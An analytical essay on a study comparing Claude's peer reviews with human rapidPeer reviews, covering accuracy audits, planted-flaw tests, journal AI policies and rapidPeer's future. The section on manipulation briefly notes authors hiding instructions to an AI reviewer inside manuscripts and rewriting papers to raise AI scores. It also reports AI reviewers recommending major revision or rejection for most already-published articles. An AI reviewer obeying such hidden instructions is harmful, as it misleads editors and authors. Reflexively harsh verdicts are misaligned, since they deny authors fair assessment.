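There were no failures in 651 tries, so the true rate of invented references of this kind is probably below about 0.6 percent. But a book or an old article without such an identifier would not have been checked.

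A real article can still be irrelevant, so the researchers also examined how Claude used a sample of the references. In 99 of the 100 cases they could judge, the reference fitted the point Claude was making.

Web search helped Claude a lot here, as did its prompt, which also told it to link each reference. This is the right way to set up an AI reviewer, and it clearly works. But it doesn't show that the same model would avoid inventing references when working from memory, which is when the problem usually arises.

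The claim audit covered only the matched reviews. King and Worthington's introduction mentions the absence of fabricated sources and the lower rate of incorrect claims in the same sentence, so a reader could easily assume both describe the same reviews. The 132 wins were also by the tuned reviews, so the audit doesn't show how accurate the winning reviews were.

The tuned reviews may well have been as accurate as the audited ones, since the model and the manuscripts were the same. But the custom prompt told Claude to lead with the two or three most important problems, and bold criticisms may be wrong more often than modest ones. Auditing the tuned reviews in the same way would show whether they were as accurate.

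### Finding errors that somebody planted

A reviewer who makes no false claims can still miss real flaws. Suppose a paper has ten serious flaws. A cautious reviewer makes three criticisms, all correct, but misses the other seven flaws. Another reviewer makes twenty criticisms, of which nine identify real flaws and eleven are wrong. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real flaws that the reviewer finds.

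The Harvard audit is closer to a test of precision. It can't measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in the 124 manuscripts. One way to get such a list is to insert errors deliberately.

Brian and colleagues (2026) did this with reports of clinical trials. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that the 15 language models they tested found between 53 and 99 percent of the errors on average, while human reviewers found about 27 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one in the Harvard study, did best.

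The human figure comes from an earlier study, in which 607 reviewers read the first of the two sets of manuscripts. The models may have been trained on those papers, or even on the list of errors, so Brian and colleagues added a second set, made from randomised trials published in 2026 and containing the same 14 types of error. Because the 607 reviewers never saw the second set, the direct comparison with people relies on the papers that the models are more likely to have been trained on.

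Two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews without knowing who had written them. They used a fixed answer key, so they only had to decide whether a review mentioned a particular error. This left much less room for bias towards AI writing than there was when GPT-5.5 chose the better of two reviews. But an answer key doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that lists every conceivable problem will score well.

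Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that this experiment has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. The objection is partly fair, because reports of randomised trials follow a standard format that a reviewer can go through with a checklist, while a lot of reviewing is about whether a result matters and whether the argument holds together. Still, catching serious errors is one of the main reasons to have reviewers, and 27 percent is a poor score.

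AI models do much worse in a different version of the test. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws.

The two ranges overlap, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. The flaws used in Hamroun's study were probably harder to find, because they came from many fields and there was no standard list to work through. Two of the four models were also open-weight models, which anyone can download and which tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones.

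Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, without planted flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5 to 100 percent. Hamroun takes this as a sign that the models raise too many false alarms, since the articles had already passed review at top journals. That is a little harsh, because published papers have real faults too, and a request for major revision isn't a false statement. But a model that always asks for major revision doesn't help an editor tell a sound paper from a flawed one, even if every sentence in its reviews would pass the Harvard audit.

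## What journals could do with AI reviews

King and Worthington think journals could use AI reviews to publish papers faster, improve them and make reviewing less adversarial, but they also see "concerning downsides". Their experiment tested none of these effects, so the proposals have much weaker support than the comparison of AI and human reviews.

The mildest option is to keep human review and add AI to it, as the AAAI-26 conference did with its labelled AI reviews. King and Worthington note that earlier researchers had recommended nothing beyond this. According to 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), they also discuss the boldest option, ending routine human review. AI would do most of the reviewing, a human editor would still make the final decision, and outside experts would help only when the editor needed them.

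Turner quotes a more specific proposal, in which the journal publishes an official prompt that every author has to run. Authors submit the resulting review with the paper, along with a letter on any remaining questions or disagreements with the AI. Turner also describes how the editor could use this material, which makes this plan the fullest of the three.

### One paper, from draft to decision

Suppose a political scientist has written a paper arguing that postal voting raised turnout in local elections. Under the full plan, its route to a decision might look like this:

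1. The author gives an AI model the manuscript and the journal's official prompt. The review raises two serious problems (the towns that adopted postal voting were already getting richer, and the paper ignores a similar study from another country) and a dozen small ones.
2. The author revises the paper and runs the prompt again, as many times as seems worthwhile.
3. The author submits the paper with the final AI review, which still asks for data on individual voters. In the letter, the author explains that the election office destroyed those records years ago.
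4. The editor gets a second AI review, using a prompt that the journal keeps private.
5. If the case is hard, the editor asks human experts for help.
6. The editor decides.

The author learns about the two serious problems in an afternoon instead of several months, and from a program with no stake in the topic. That could make reviewing less adversarial, because the author fixes the embarrassing mistakes before any colleague sees them.

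Paul Bloom had already made a similar, half-serious proposal, also with a public prompt. Turner reports that Bloom tried this on a paper already submitted to a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the review before the paper was submitted. But Claude's advice may have been too harsh, because in Hamroun's study AI models recommended major revision or rejection in about three-quarters of their reviews of articles that top journals had published.

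The private prompt is there because the author has been using the public one to revise the paper. By the third round, a clean review may mean that the paper is good, or only that the author has learned how to get one. Baumann and colleagues showed that rewriting a paper without improving the science can raise its AI scores.

AI reviews vary from run to run, so an author could also cheat without changing the paper, by running the official prompt ten times and submitting the most favorable review. If each review includes a score, and a paper's scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of ten will be about 0.8 points above the average. Journals could prevent this by running the final official review themselves.

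The plan saves human effort only if most cases are easy. A journal with 1,000 submissions a year and two reviewers for each needs 2,000 reports. If the editor consults two reviewers on only one paper in five, it needs 400. Those reports could also be much shorter. According to 字母榜, the Stanford political scientist Yiqing Xu thinks journals still need human experts, but the experts no longer need to write 1,500-word reports. In the postal voting case, the editor might just ask a specialist whether the argument holds without data on individual voters.

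That is a sensible use of a specialist's time, but the editor has to know which cases are hard. If both AI reviews miss a fatal flaw, the paper looks easy and no human expert reviews it. This could happen quite often, because the best model in Hamroun's study missed about 40 percent of the planted flaws, and AI reviewers tend to notice the same things.

A journal could estimate how often it misses serious problems in easy-looking papers by sending a random sample of them to human reviewers anyway. The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers found nothing seriously wrong with 20 such papers, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as 14 percent. With 100 clean papers, it would probably be below 3 percent.

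### AI help for human reviewers

A journal that finds all this too risky can use AI to improve human reviewers' reports. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. Their system privately suggested changes to reviewers where a comment was vague, mistaken about the paper or unprofessional. Automatic checks blocked suggestions that seemed unreliable, and reviewers were free to ignore the rest.

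About 27 percent of the reviewers who received AI suggestions revised their reports, adding 80 words on average. Together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. Researchers who compared reports without knowing which had been revised found the revised ones more informative. Reviewers in the AI feedback group also had longer discussions with authors afterwards.

The feedback was assigned at random, so it probably caused the longer discussions, rather than keener reviewers choosing to use the tool. But reports grew by only about 22 words on average across everyone who received suggestions. The system also gave reviewers extra work, so it can't solve the shortage of reviewers.

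In their trial, Thakkar and colleagues showed that AI can make a human report somewhat better. In the Harvard study, King and Worthington showed that AI can write a report that judges prefer to a human one. Neither study compared AI-assisted human reports with purely AI ones, the comparison a journal choosing between these options would most want.

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) propose something between the two in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. In UC Davis' general-audience summary of the same title, they recommend that each journal use AI reviews only for tasks where it can check the AI's performance. Authors would have a right to respond, and human reviewers would remain responsible for final judgments. They also want journals to run pilots that measure turnaround time, the accuracy of decisions, reviewers' effort and the treatment of novel or risky work. The treatment of such work would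 be the hardest to measure, and it matters most to critics of AI review.

Journals could also pay their reviewers. The newsletter Scalene (2026) points to growing evidence that paid reviewers work faster and write better reports. Washington University charged roughly $500 per submission for rapidPeer reviews. At that rate, a journal with 1,000 submissions a year would need half a million dollars annually, which few social science journals could afford. In June, Scalene concluded that AI review is "possibly best done by the author for now".

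### Deciding which papers deserve publication

King and Worthington did not ask Claude which of the 124 papers a journal should accept. EconoTimes reports that they want more evidence before anyone applies the results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. The full plan also depends on several things the study didn't examine, such as whether authors can improve a paper over repeated rounds with an AI and whether editors can make good decisions from two AI reviews and a letter.

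Other studies give mixed evidence on how well AI judges the worth of research. GPT-5 Pro's rankings of economics papers agreed with experts' rankings about as well as the experts' rankings agreed with each other. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, cites a similar result for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree. But its developers calibrated it on past reviews from ICLR, so it may have learned what that conference's reviewers like. Two human reviewers also don't agree very much, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

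Results from a test called TASTE are less encouraging. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's score is roughly 50 to 70 percent, so it may have done only slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

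The newer models are better at almost everything else, so this suggests that skill at finding errors doesn't automatically bring good judgment about what is worth doing. TASTE is an imperfect guide for journals because a proposal has no results yet, while an editor can see what the author found. AI safety is also a young field in which experts may disagree about what matters. But the editor of a leading journal has to choose between sound papers, and the TASTE result is more relevant to that task than the 132 wins at giving advice.

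Turner wants an accountable person to make this choice in any case. In the March paper with Agnieszka Swiatecka-Urban and Arjun Krishnan, Turner proposed using AI for quality control and leaving judgments of novelty and feasibility to people. Turner now thinks that proposal was perhaps a little too conservative about how much AI can help authors, but not about using AI to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a particular journal.

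Journals would still have reason to keep an accountable editor even if AI became good at choosing papers. An author can complain to a named editor, and a scholarly society can replace an editor who keeps making bad decisions, but no one can hold a language model responsible in these ways. Ordinary review isn't very accountable either, since reviewers are anonymous and editors often say they are just following the reports, but that is a reason to make editors answer for their decisions more often.

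The bigger danger is that the editor will be accountable in name only. An editor who must decide on forty submissions in a week, each with two fluent AI reviews, will be tempted to skim the reviews and follow their recommendations. AI summaries are a poor substitute for the paper. Dolan describes an analysis in which chatbots often stated scientific findings more broadly than human experts did. Turner's safeguard works only if the editor has time to read the paper.

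### Whether research would become more uniform

King and Worthington suggest that widespread AI review could narrow research perspectives. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), an economic model of science with AI, shows one way this could happen. In the model, an AI referee accepts every paper that reaches the same answer to a question as it does. It accepts only some of the papers that reach a different answer, whether or not they are right.

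Suppose an AI referee has the wrong answer to a question, and researchers working without AI write 100 papers on it. Eighty papers give the right answer, and 20 give the same wrong answer as the AI. The AI accepts all 20 of the wrong papers. If it also accepts one in five of the correct papers, journals will publish 20 wrong papers and 16 correct ones. A reader who counts them will conclude that the wrong answer is correct, although four-fifths of the researchers found the right one.

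It gets worse if some researchers use the AI to write their papers, because in the model those papers repeat the AI's answer. The published record stays correct only if the share of papers written with AI is below

*s̄* = 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *r*))

Here *q* is the chance that a paper written without AI is right, and *r* is the chance that the referee accepts a paper that disagrees with it. If *q* is 0.8 and the referee accepts every paper, the record stays right as long as fewer than 37.5 percent of papers are AI-written. If the referee accepts half of the papers that disagree with it, that limit drops to about 17 percent. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the limit is negative, so the record is wrong even if nobody writes with AI.

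The model's most important assumption is that the AI can't tell a good dissenting paper from a bad one. This is probably too pessimistic. In the Harvard claim audit, Claude described what was in the manuscripts more accurately than the experts did, so it should at least notice when a dissenting paper has strong evidence. But King and Worthington cite research in which AI failed to recognise or reward novelty. The model also leaves out the editor, who can overrule the AI in the Harvard plan.

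Human reviewers also resist unorthodox findings, which King and Worthington list among the faults of the current system. But they differ from one another, so an author can improve the odds by trying more journals. If an unorthodox paper has a 20 percent chance at each journal, and the journals decide independently, an author who tries five has a 67 percent chance of publishing it. If all five rely on the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance stays at 20 percent.

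Authors may also change what they work on. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), an essay on a statistics blog, argues that AI checks will have this effect even if they only advise human reviewers. Once authors know what the checks reward, they put more effort into signs of methodological rigour and less into better theory or exploratory work. A public prompt would strengthen this incentive, because authors could see exactly what the journal is checking.

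Journals can best keep AI reviews from becoming uniform by writing different prompts. A theory journal can ask mostly about the argument, and a journal that wants exploratory work can tell the AI not to demand a confirmatory experiment. The author's letter also helps, because an unorthodox author can use it to explain why the AI's standard objection is wrong. But if journals all copy the first prompt that one of them publishes, most of this variety will disappear.

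### Dependence on a few companies

King and Worthington also discuss the collective worry that a few AI providers could gain a lot of influence over research. If a company changes its model in April, authors who submit in May may face a different standard from those who submitted in March, even though no editor decided to change it. The company could also raise its prices or withdraw the model.

A journal can protect itself against most of this fairly easily. The prompt is ordinary text that works with any company's model, so the journal can switch providers without much trouble. Before switching, it can run the new model on a few dozen old papers and check whether the reviews are harsher or leave out something important. It could also use an open-weight model, which it can keep on its own computers for as long as it likes, though these models tend to be weaker.

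AI reviewers from different companies raise many of the same points. Using three providers protects a journal from a price rise, but the journal still needs human reviewers to get independent opinions.

### Manipulation, confidentiality and blame

Authors may write manuscripts to sway an AI reviewer. A crude way to do this is to hide instructions to the AI in the file. Journals can look for hidden text and treat it as misconduct, and a human editor who reads the paper adds some protection. Authors who adopt the style that AI models reward are much harder to deal with. If authors revise against a public prompt, writing for the AI is more or less part of the process. Using a private prompt for the second review helps, but authors will gradually learn what it contains if editors quote that review in their decision letters.

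Confidentiality is easier to protect in this plan than in ordinary AI-assisted review. The author runs the public prompt, and authors may show their own unpublished work to anyone they like. Only the second review requires the journal to send somebody else's manuscript to an AI company. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, tells journals not to upload manuscripts where they can't assure confidentiality, unless the author explicitly agrees. A journal could ask for that permission on the submission form. (Authors who need a publication may not feel very free to refuse, so the journal should offer them human review instead.)

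Both kinds of AI review will also contain mistakes, and the editor is responsible for any decision based on them. Suppose the second AI review wrongly claims that a statistical method is invalid, and the editor rejects the paper for that reason. The editor may not know the method well enough to spot the mistake, and the author's letter can't address the mistake because the author wrote it before the second review.

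Journals should therefore show the author the second review before rejecting a paper because of it, in line with the right to respond that Bhargava and colleagues recommend. This would reveal something about the private prompt and so weaken the journal's protection against manipulation. Fairness to authors seems worth that loss, since a wrongful rejection can set an author back a year, and the journal can always rewrite its prompt.

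### Long lists of minor points

AI reviews tend to raise many points, with an average of 26 per review in *PeerReveal*. If an author spends 15 minutes answering each one, the replies alone take six and a half hours. Some of the requested changes will take weeks. Authors may also make pointless changes just to address the AI's comments, which could make the paper longer and duller.

King and Worthington's plan partly avoids this, because the letter only has to cover unresolved disagreements between the author and the AI. Its length then depends on how many objections the AI keeps producing. If the official prompt always produces a request for one more robustness check, no amount of revision will lead to a clean review, and a nervous author will keep revising.

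Journals can ask AI reviewers for fewer points. The tuned prompt in the Harvard study told Claude to begin with the two or three most important problems and not to pad. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) presents EquiReview-R, a system that checks criticisms against the evidence, removes weak ones, and looks for anything important that is missing. The resulting reviews were shorter and better supported, and still covered the important issues. A journal could also require replies only to problems that would change the paper's conclusion.

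### Review as a conversation

Erz agrees that AI reviews papers well but disagrees that people can therefore stop reviewing. Erz sees review as a conversation among scholars and argues that a field that hands it over to AI loses part of what science is for. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

It matters who writes a review, because reviewing a paper can benefit the reviewer as well as the author. A professor who reviews the postal voting paper may learn about a new source of data, change their mind about turnout, or realise that a graduate student should talk to the author. If an AI writes the review instead, the author still gets advice, but the professor misses these benefits.

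The loss could be greatest for junior academics. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. Reading unfinished work and explaining what is wrong with it is good practice for people learning to do research. Yet Verma also notes that early-career researchers already have too much to do, and writing rushed reports doesn't make them better scholars.

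Double-blind review is also a rather poor way to discuss research. Authors and reviewers exchange one or two anonymous messages over several months, and an editor decides what happens next. Much of the better discussion in science takes place in seminars and published replies. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bloom's journal, publishes commentaries from other researchers alongside its main articles. If AI saved reviewers time, journals could encourage more of this kind of discussion.

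Researchers might instead use the time to write more papers. Erz's argument is therefore strongest against the proposal to end routine human review, and weakest against authors using AI before they submit, which Erz does too.

### What journals allow now

Most current rules cover what reviewers may do, and they differ even within one field. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* compares two leading finance journals. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft or edit their reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, doesn't let reviewers give an AI tool any part of a manuscript. They may use AI only to improve the language of a report or search the literature, and they must disclose it.

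Elsevier's position is more typical. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports that most publishers prohibit uploading manuscripts to consumer AI tools, and that many authors are uncomfortable with AI-generated reviews. EIFL reproduces a recommendation from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) that reviewers should not write reports with generative AI. The DOAJ is more permissive about journals' use of AI, but says they should disclose their tools, validate them and have people check the results.

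PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, is revising its policy. Sansing (2026) writes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the platform expects people to author all reviews. Its staff had noticed some reviews that seemed to be undeclared AI work, and reviewers who properly declared their AI use but published several reviews very quickly. PREreview wants the policy to make AI use clear without punishing people for it.

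Some Chinese journals also restrict editors and authors. 岳 (2026), in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范*, reports that *Consumer Economics* (消费经济) forbids reviewers to let AI do the substantive reviewing and tells editors not to use it in place of human academic judgment. Its authors may use AI only for secondary work such as literature searches and proofreading. *Vocational and Technical Education* (职业技术教育) bars AI-generated reports unless its editors authorise them, and doesn't let AI replace editors' decisions.

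The table shows how these rules would apply to the main steps in the proposals. A dash means the rules described above don't address that step.

| Rules | Author gets an AI review before submitting | Reviewer has AI write the report | Editor uses an AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | – | Forbidden | – |
| *Journal of Finance* | – | Allowed, with fact-checking | – |
| ICMJE | Allowed, with disclosure | Only with confidentiality or the author's permission, and disclosure | Same as for reviewers |
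| DOAJ | Allowed, with disclosure | Advised against | Allowed if people check the result |
| *Consumer Economics* | Not among the permitted uses | Forbidden | Not as a substitute for human judgment |
| *Vocational and Technical Education* | – | Forbidden without authorisation | Not as a substitute for the editor's decision |
| PREreview | – | People must be the authors | – |

The part of the Harvard plan that authors would carry out faces the fewest obstacles. Turner recommends that authors start now by giving a current AI model their manuscript and the journal's reviewer guidelines, then drafting a reply to its points as if a person had raised them. Of the rules in the table, only those of *Consumer Economics* seem to conflict with this, because criticism of an argument isn't secondary work.

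The editor's part is harder. A journal that follows the ICMJE guidance could run the private prompt with the author's permission. *Consumer Economics* would need new rules before it could end routine human review, and ending it would be hard to reconcile with the DOAJ's wish for people to check AI output. Elsevier bars reviewers from uploading even one page of a manuscript for fear of a leak. That rule doesn't directly cover editors, but Elsevier would presumably object to an editor uploading the whole manuscript.

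Reviewers' actual practice differs from these rules. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, an AI detector classified about 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Detectors make mistakes, but reviewers also report using AI themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) is a randomised experiment and survey at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. 新智元 reports that 22.5 percent of the surveyed reviewers who were told not to use AI admitted using it. The true share is probably higher, since some people will not admit to breaking a rule.

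The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) warns that this gap between policy and practice will keep growing unless publishers agree on practical guidance. If journals don't provide official AI reviews, many authors may get secret ones instead. A hurried reviewer generates the review with an improvised prompt, possibly through a consumer account that gives the manuscript little protection, and the editor counts it as an expert's opinion.

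## What the finding means for rapidPeer

King told Jones in early November that "we're going to have to pivot what the organization does", but gave no details, and nobody has announced that rapidPeer will close. The reporter also writes that the result throws the service's future into doubt, but neither King nor Worthington is quoted as saying so. In the abstract and introduction of the revised paper, King and Worthington discuss what the result could mean for journals but don't mention plans for their own service.

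On 26 November, IQSS's roadmap for rapidPeer still listed Harvard, Washington University and Notre Dame as supported universities and included plans to grow. This is weak evidence that the service is still running, since universities often leave old pages up. The last direct sign that it was taking papers came in August, before the study, when its main page still had a Submit button. It probably still takes them, because nothing suggests that it stopped.

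Worthington once had much bigger plans for rapidPeer. In an article online by April 2023, he told Gottesman and Bernhardt that the hope was to keep the programme going "in perpetuity" and eventually make it a pilot for other institutions. Two other universities did join. He also thought that journal reviews could become more like the programme's. If journals start asking authors to run an official AI review before submitting, constructive advice at that stage could become normal everywhere, but it would come from AI instead of rapidPeer's reviewers.

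### Why rapidPeer has more to lose than a journal

The finding affects rapidPeer more directly than it affects journals, because the study compared advice to authors, which is rapidPeer's main product. A journal that accepted all of the study's findings would still have to choose which papers to publish. rapidPeer's reviewers may suggest places to publish, but rapidPeer doesn't make that choice.

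The result also applies more directly to rapidPeer than to anyone else, because the study used IQSS's own reviewers and instructions and every eligible paper IQSS had received. The editor of a chemistry journal, for example, would have to guess whether a finding about social science drafts holds for chemistry.

However, rapidPeer's authors rated only the human reviews, which most of them liked. GPT-5.5 and three former editors preferred the AI's advice, but authors' preferences should matter most for a service meant for them. The life scientists whom Lemberger and colleagues surveyed preferred their human reviews, though most of them were comparing several human reviews with one AI review.

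Authors can also stop using rapidPeer. Anyone who wants to publish in a journal has to accept its review process, but most people use rapidPeer by choice. They can instead give their draft to a current AI model themselves, as Turner recommends and Erz already does.

### Turnaround, cost and repeat use

A rapidPeer review takes about four weeks, according to IQSS, which was very fast when the alternative was journal review. In 2023 Worthington said researchers wanted to know why they should go through a process that added a month. He answered that the advice could save them many months later.

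That argument is much harder to make now, because an author who gets good advice from an AI model on the day the draft is ready can have the later savings without the extra month. King and Worthington don't say how long each AI review took when they describe how they generated them. While discussing how AI could make reviewing more efficient in general, King asked Jones to imagine a review process that takes a week and a half. Even that whole process would take less than half as long as one rapidPeer review.

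On cost, the only public figure is Washington University's 2023 price of about $500 per submission. King and Worthington don't give a price for the AI reviews in their description of the method. At $500 each, the study's 134 human reviews would have cost about $67,000, or roughly $9,000 a year. (This leaves out grant proposals and other documents, and one partner's price may not cover all of IQSS's costs.)

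So replacing the reviewers would save very little at the service's present size. Cost matters far more if rapidPeer wants to grow. Reviewing ten times as many papers would cost about $90,000 a year at the same price. IQSS would also have to find ten times as many suitable experts, which AI reviews would make unnecessary.

An author who sends revised drafts back to the same human reviewer, as Kosuke Imai did, would wait twelve weeks for three rounds at the average pace, plus the time for revisions. The three rounds would cost about $1,500 if each cost as much as a new submission. With an AI reviewer, an author can get another review after every change. But the study didn't include repeated AI reviews of revised drafts, so nobody knows whether Claude's third review would be as useful as its first.

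### What the study didn't test

rapidPeer also takes grant proposals, book proposals and pre-registration plans, and none of these were in the study.

AI is good at checks such as catching a table that contradicts the text, but a pre-registration plan has no results to check yet. The most useful advice may be about what will go wrong in practice. Suppose a researcher plans to interview village leaders in September, when half of them will be away for the harvest. Someone who has done fieldwork there may notice the problem at once. A language model might flag it too, but it has less to learn from because researchers rarely publish accounts of their failed surveys. Advice is also more useful at this stage because the author can still change how they collect the data.

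Grant proposals raise a similar difficulty. A professor who has sat on a funding panel knows which promises the panel tends to disbelieve. Models did poorly in the TASTE test, which asked them to choose the better of two research proposals, but a model that is bad at choosing between proposals could still be good at improving one.

Books may be the clearest case for keeping human reviewers. The political scientist Yuhua Wang used the programme to gauge interest in a book manuscript and called it invaluable for the revision. If an expert is bored by the third chapter, the author learns how someone who might buy or assign the book reacts to it, whereas a model can only predict that reaction.

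Worthington aims to help early-career researchers who lack a network. Double-blind review weakens this as a reason to keep human reviewers, because a graduate student with a brilliant draft stays anonymous and so doesn't gain a contact, an invitation or a letter of recommendation. The student gets an expert's reading and an honest opinion from someone who can't hold the draft against them later. If the AI's advice is as good as the expert's, it can replace most of that, and students at universities outside the three partners can have it too.

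But an AI review is a poor replacement for the signal that a human review provides. On its submission site, rapidPeer asks authors to acknowledge the service in their papers because this shows that the manuscript has had "expert, independent review". Acknowledging a review by Claude wouldn't impress anyone, since any author can get one and rerun it until the result is favorable. The human version isn't a strong signal either. A journal editor can learn from it that an expert read the draft, but not whether the expert liked it or whether the author fixed the problems.

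King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers, which is the biggest gap in the study. Wang was sure that, without the programme's reviews, a journal would have rejected one of his papers out of hand. He may be right, but he can't know what would have happened to the paper without them.

IQSS could find out by randomly assigning new papers to a human or an AI review, but rapidPeer receives too few papers to do this quickly. Suppose 40 percent of papers with a human review end up in a good journal, compared with 55 percent of those with an AI review. A trial would need about 170 papers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At rapidPeer's usual pace, collecting 340 papers would take about 20 years.

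A better plan would be to have specialists compare each draft with its revision without knowing which kind of review the author received. If one kind of review produced improvements half a standard deviation larger, about 63 papers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Those 126 papers are slightly more than the service collected from 2019 to 2026, so the service would need to recruit authors from other universities.

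### What the service could do

Closing rapidPeer would be reasonable if authors could get equally good advice on their own, and the study suggests that they nearly can. The prompt for the tuned reviews is in the paper's appendix, so any author with access to a good model can use it. But closing would save little money, and some of that money comes from a gift that might not be available for other work. IQSS would also lose its supply of careful human reviews just when researchers need them to test newer models on grant proposals and other kinds of documents that haven't been tested.

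**Switching entirely to AI reviews** could let the service help many more people. It now accepts graduate students only if they are working on a job market paper, a limit that makes sense when every review costs hundreds of dollars. With AI reviews, it could accept any student's draft, as often as the student liked. IQSS could also provide an account with proper confidentiality terms, which is safer than having each author paste an unpublished paper into a consumer chatbot. But these are modest advantages over authors getting AI reviews on their own, and a university could provide most of them by buying a licence and posting the prompt on a web page.

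rapidPeer could offer both AI and expert reviews. The author could get an AI review first, fix the problems it finds, and then send the better draft to an expert, who wouldn't have to spend half a page on missing references and unlabelled charts. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study missed most of the points that a given human reviewer made, so much of the expert's advice would probably still be new to the author, though some of it would be wrong or trivial.

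Offering both AI and human reviews needn't cost more. If authors had to request the human review after seeing the AI one, and half didn't, the same budget would cover twice as many submissions. The requests would also show what authors think an expert adds, which the Harvard study couldn't.

IQSS could use AI for finished papers and pay experts to read book proposals, grant proposals and pre-registration plans. This option follows the evidence most closely, because it replaces people only where somebody has compared them with AI. But the lack of a comparison for the other documents doesn't mean that people review them better. A few dozen comparisons on grant proposals might easily show the same result as the comparisons on finished papers, which would remove the reason for dividing the work this way.

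Offering both AI and human reviews looks like the best choice for the next year or two. It is easy to reverse, keeps the human reviews that authors like, and would produce the evidence needed to choose among the other three options. It also fits King's word "pivot" reasonably well, though so would a complete switch to AI.

### The conflict of interest

EconoTimes reports that King and Worthington disclose their role in rapidPeer and say the findings did not favour it. The service is free to authors and belongs to a university, so they presumably have no profits at stake. But they have put years of work into it, and King called it "a beloved organization".

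If the researchers had wanted to protect the service, they could have used an older model, given it a lazy prompt, or not published. That they did none of these is a good reason to trust their honesty, but researchers can make honest mistakes, such as using a biased judge, even when they would have preferred a different answer.

The conflict of interest matters more for the words "at their best" in the paper's title. Calling rapidPeer's human reviews exceptional makes the service look good and the AI's win more impressive, so both of the researchers' interests favour this conclusion. King and Worthington rely on a survey of authors, informal talks with editors, their own judgment of the reviews, and the judgment of PhDs on the rapidPeer staff, who also have an interest in the service.

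A simple check would be to have editors with no connection to IQSS blindly rate a mix of rapidPeer reviews and good journal reports on similar papers. If the editors rated the rapidPeer reviews as only average, the AI would still have beaten paid experts, but not experts at their best.

If rapidPeer starts offering AI reviews, King and Worthington would be running a service whose value depends on AI reviews being good. A second study with the same result would then no longer go against their interests, so someone outside IQSS should run it.
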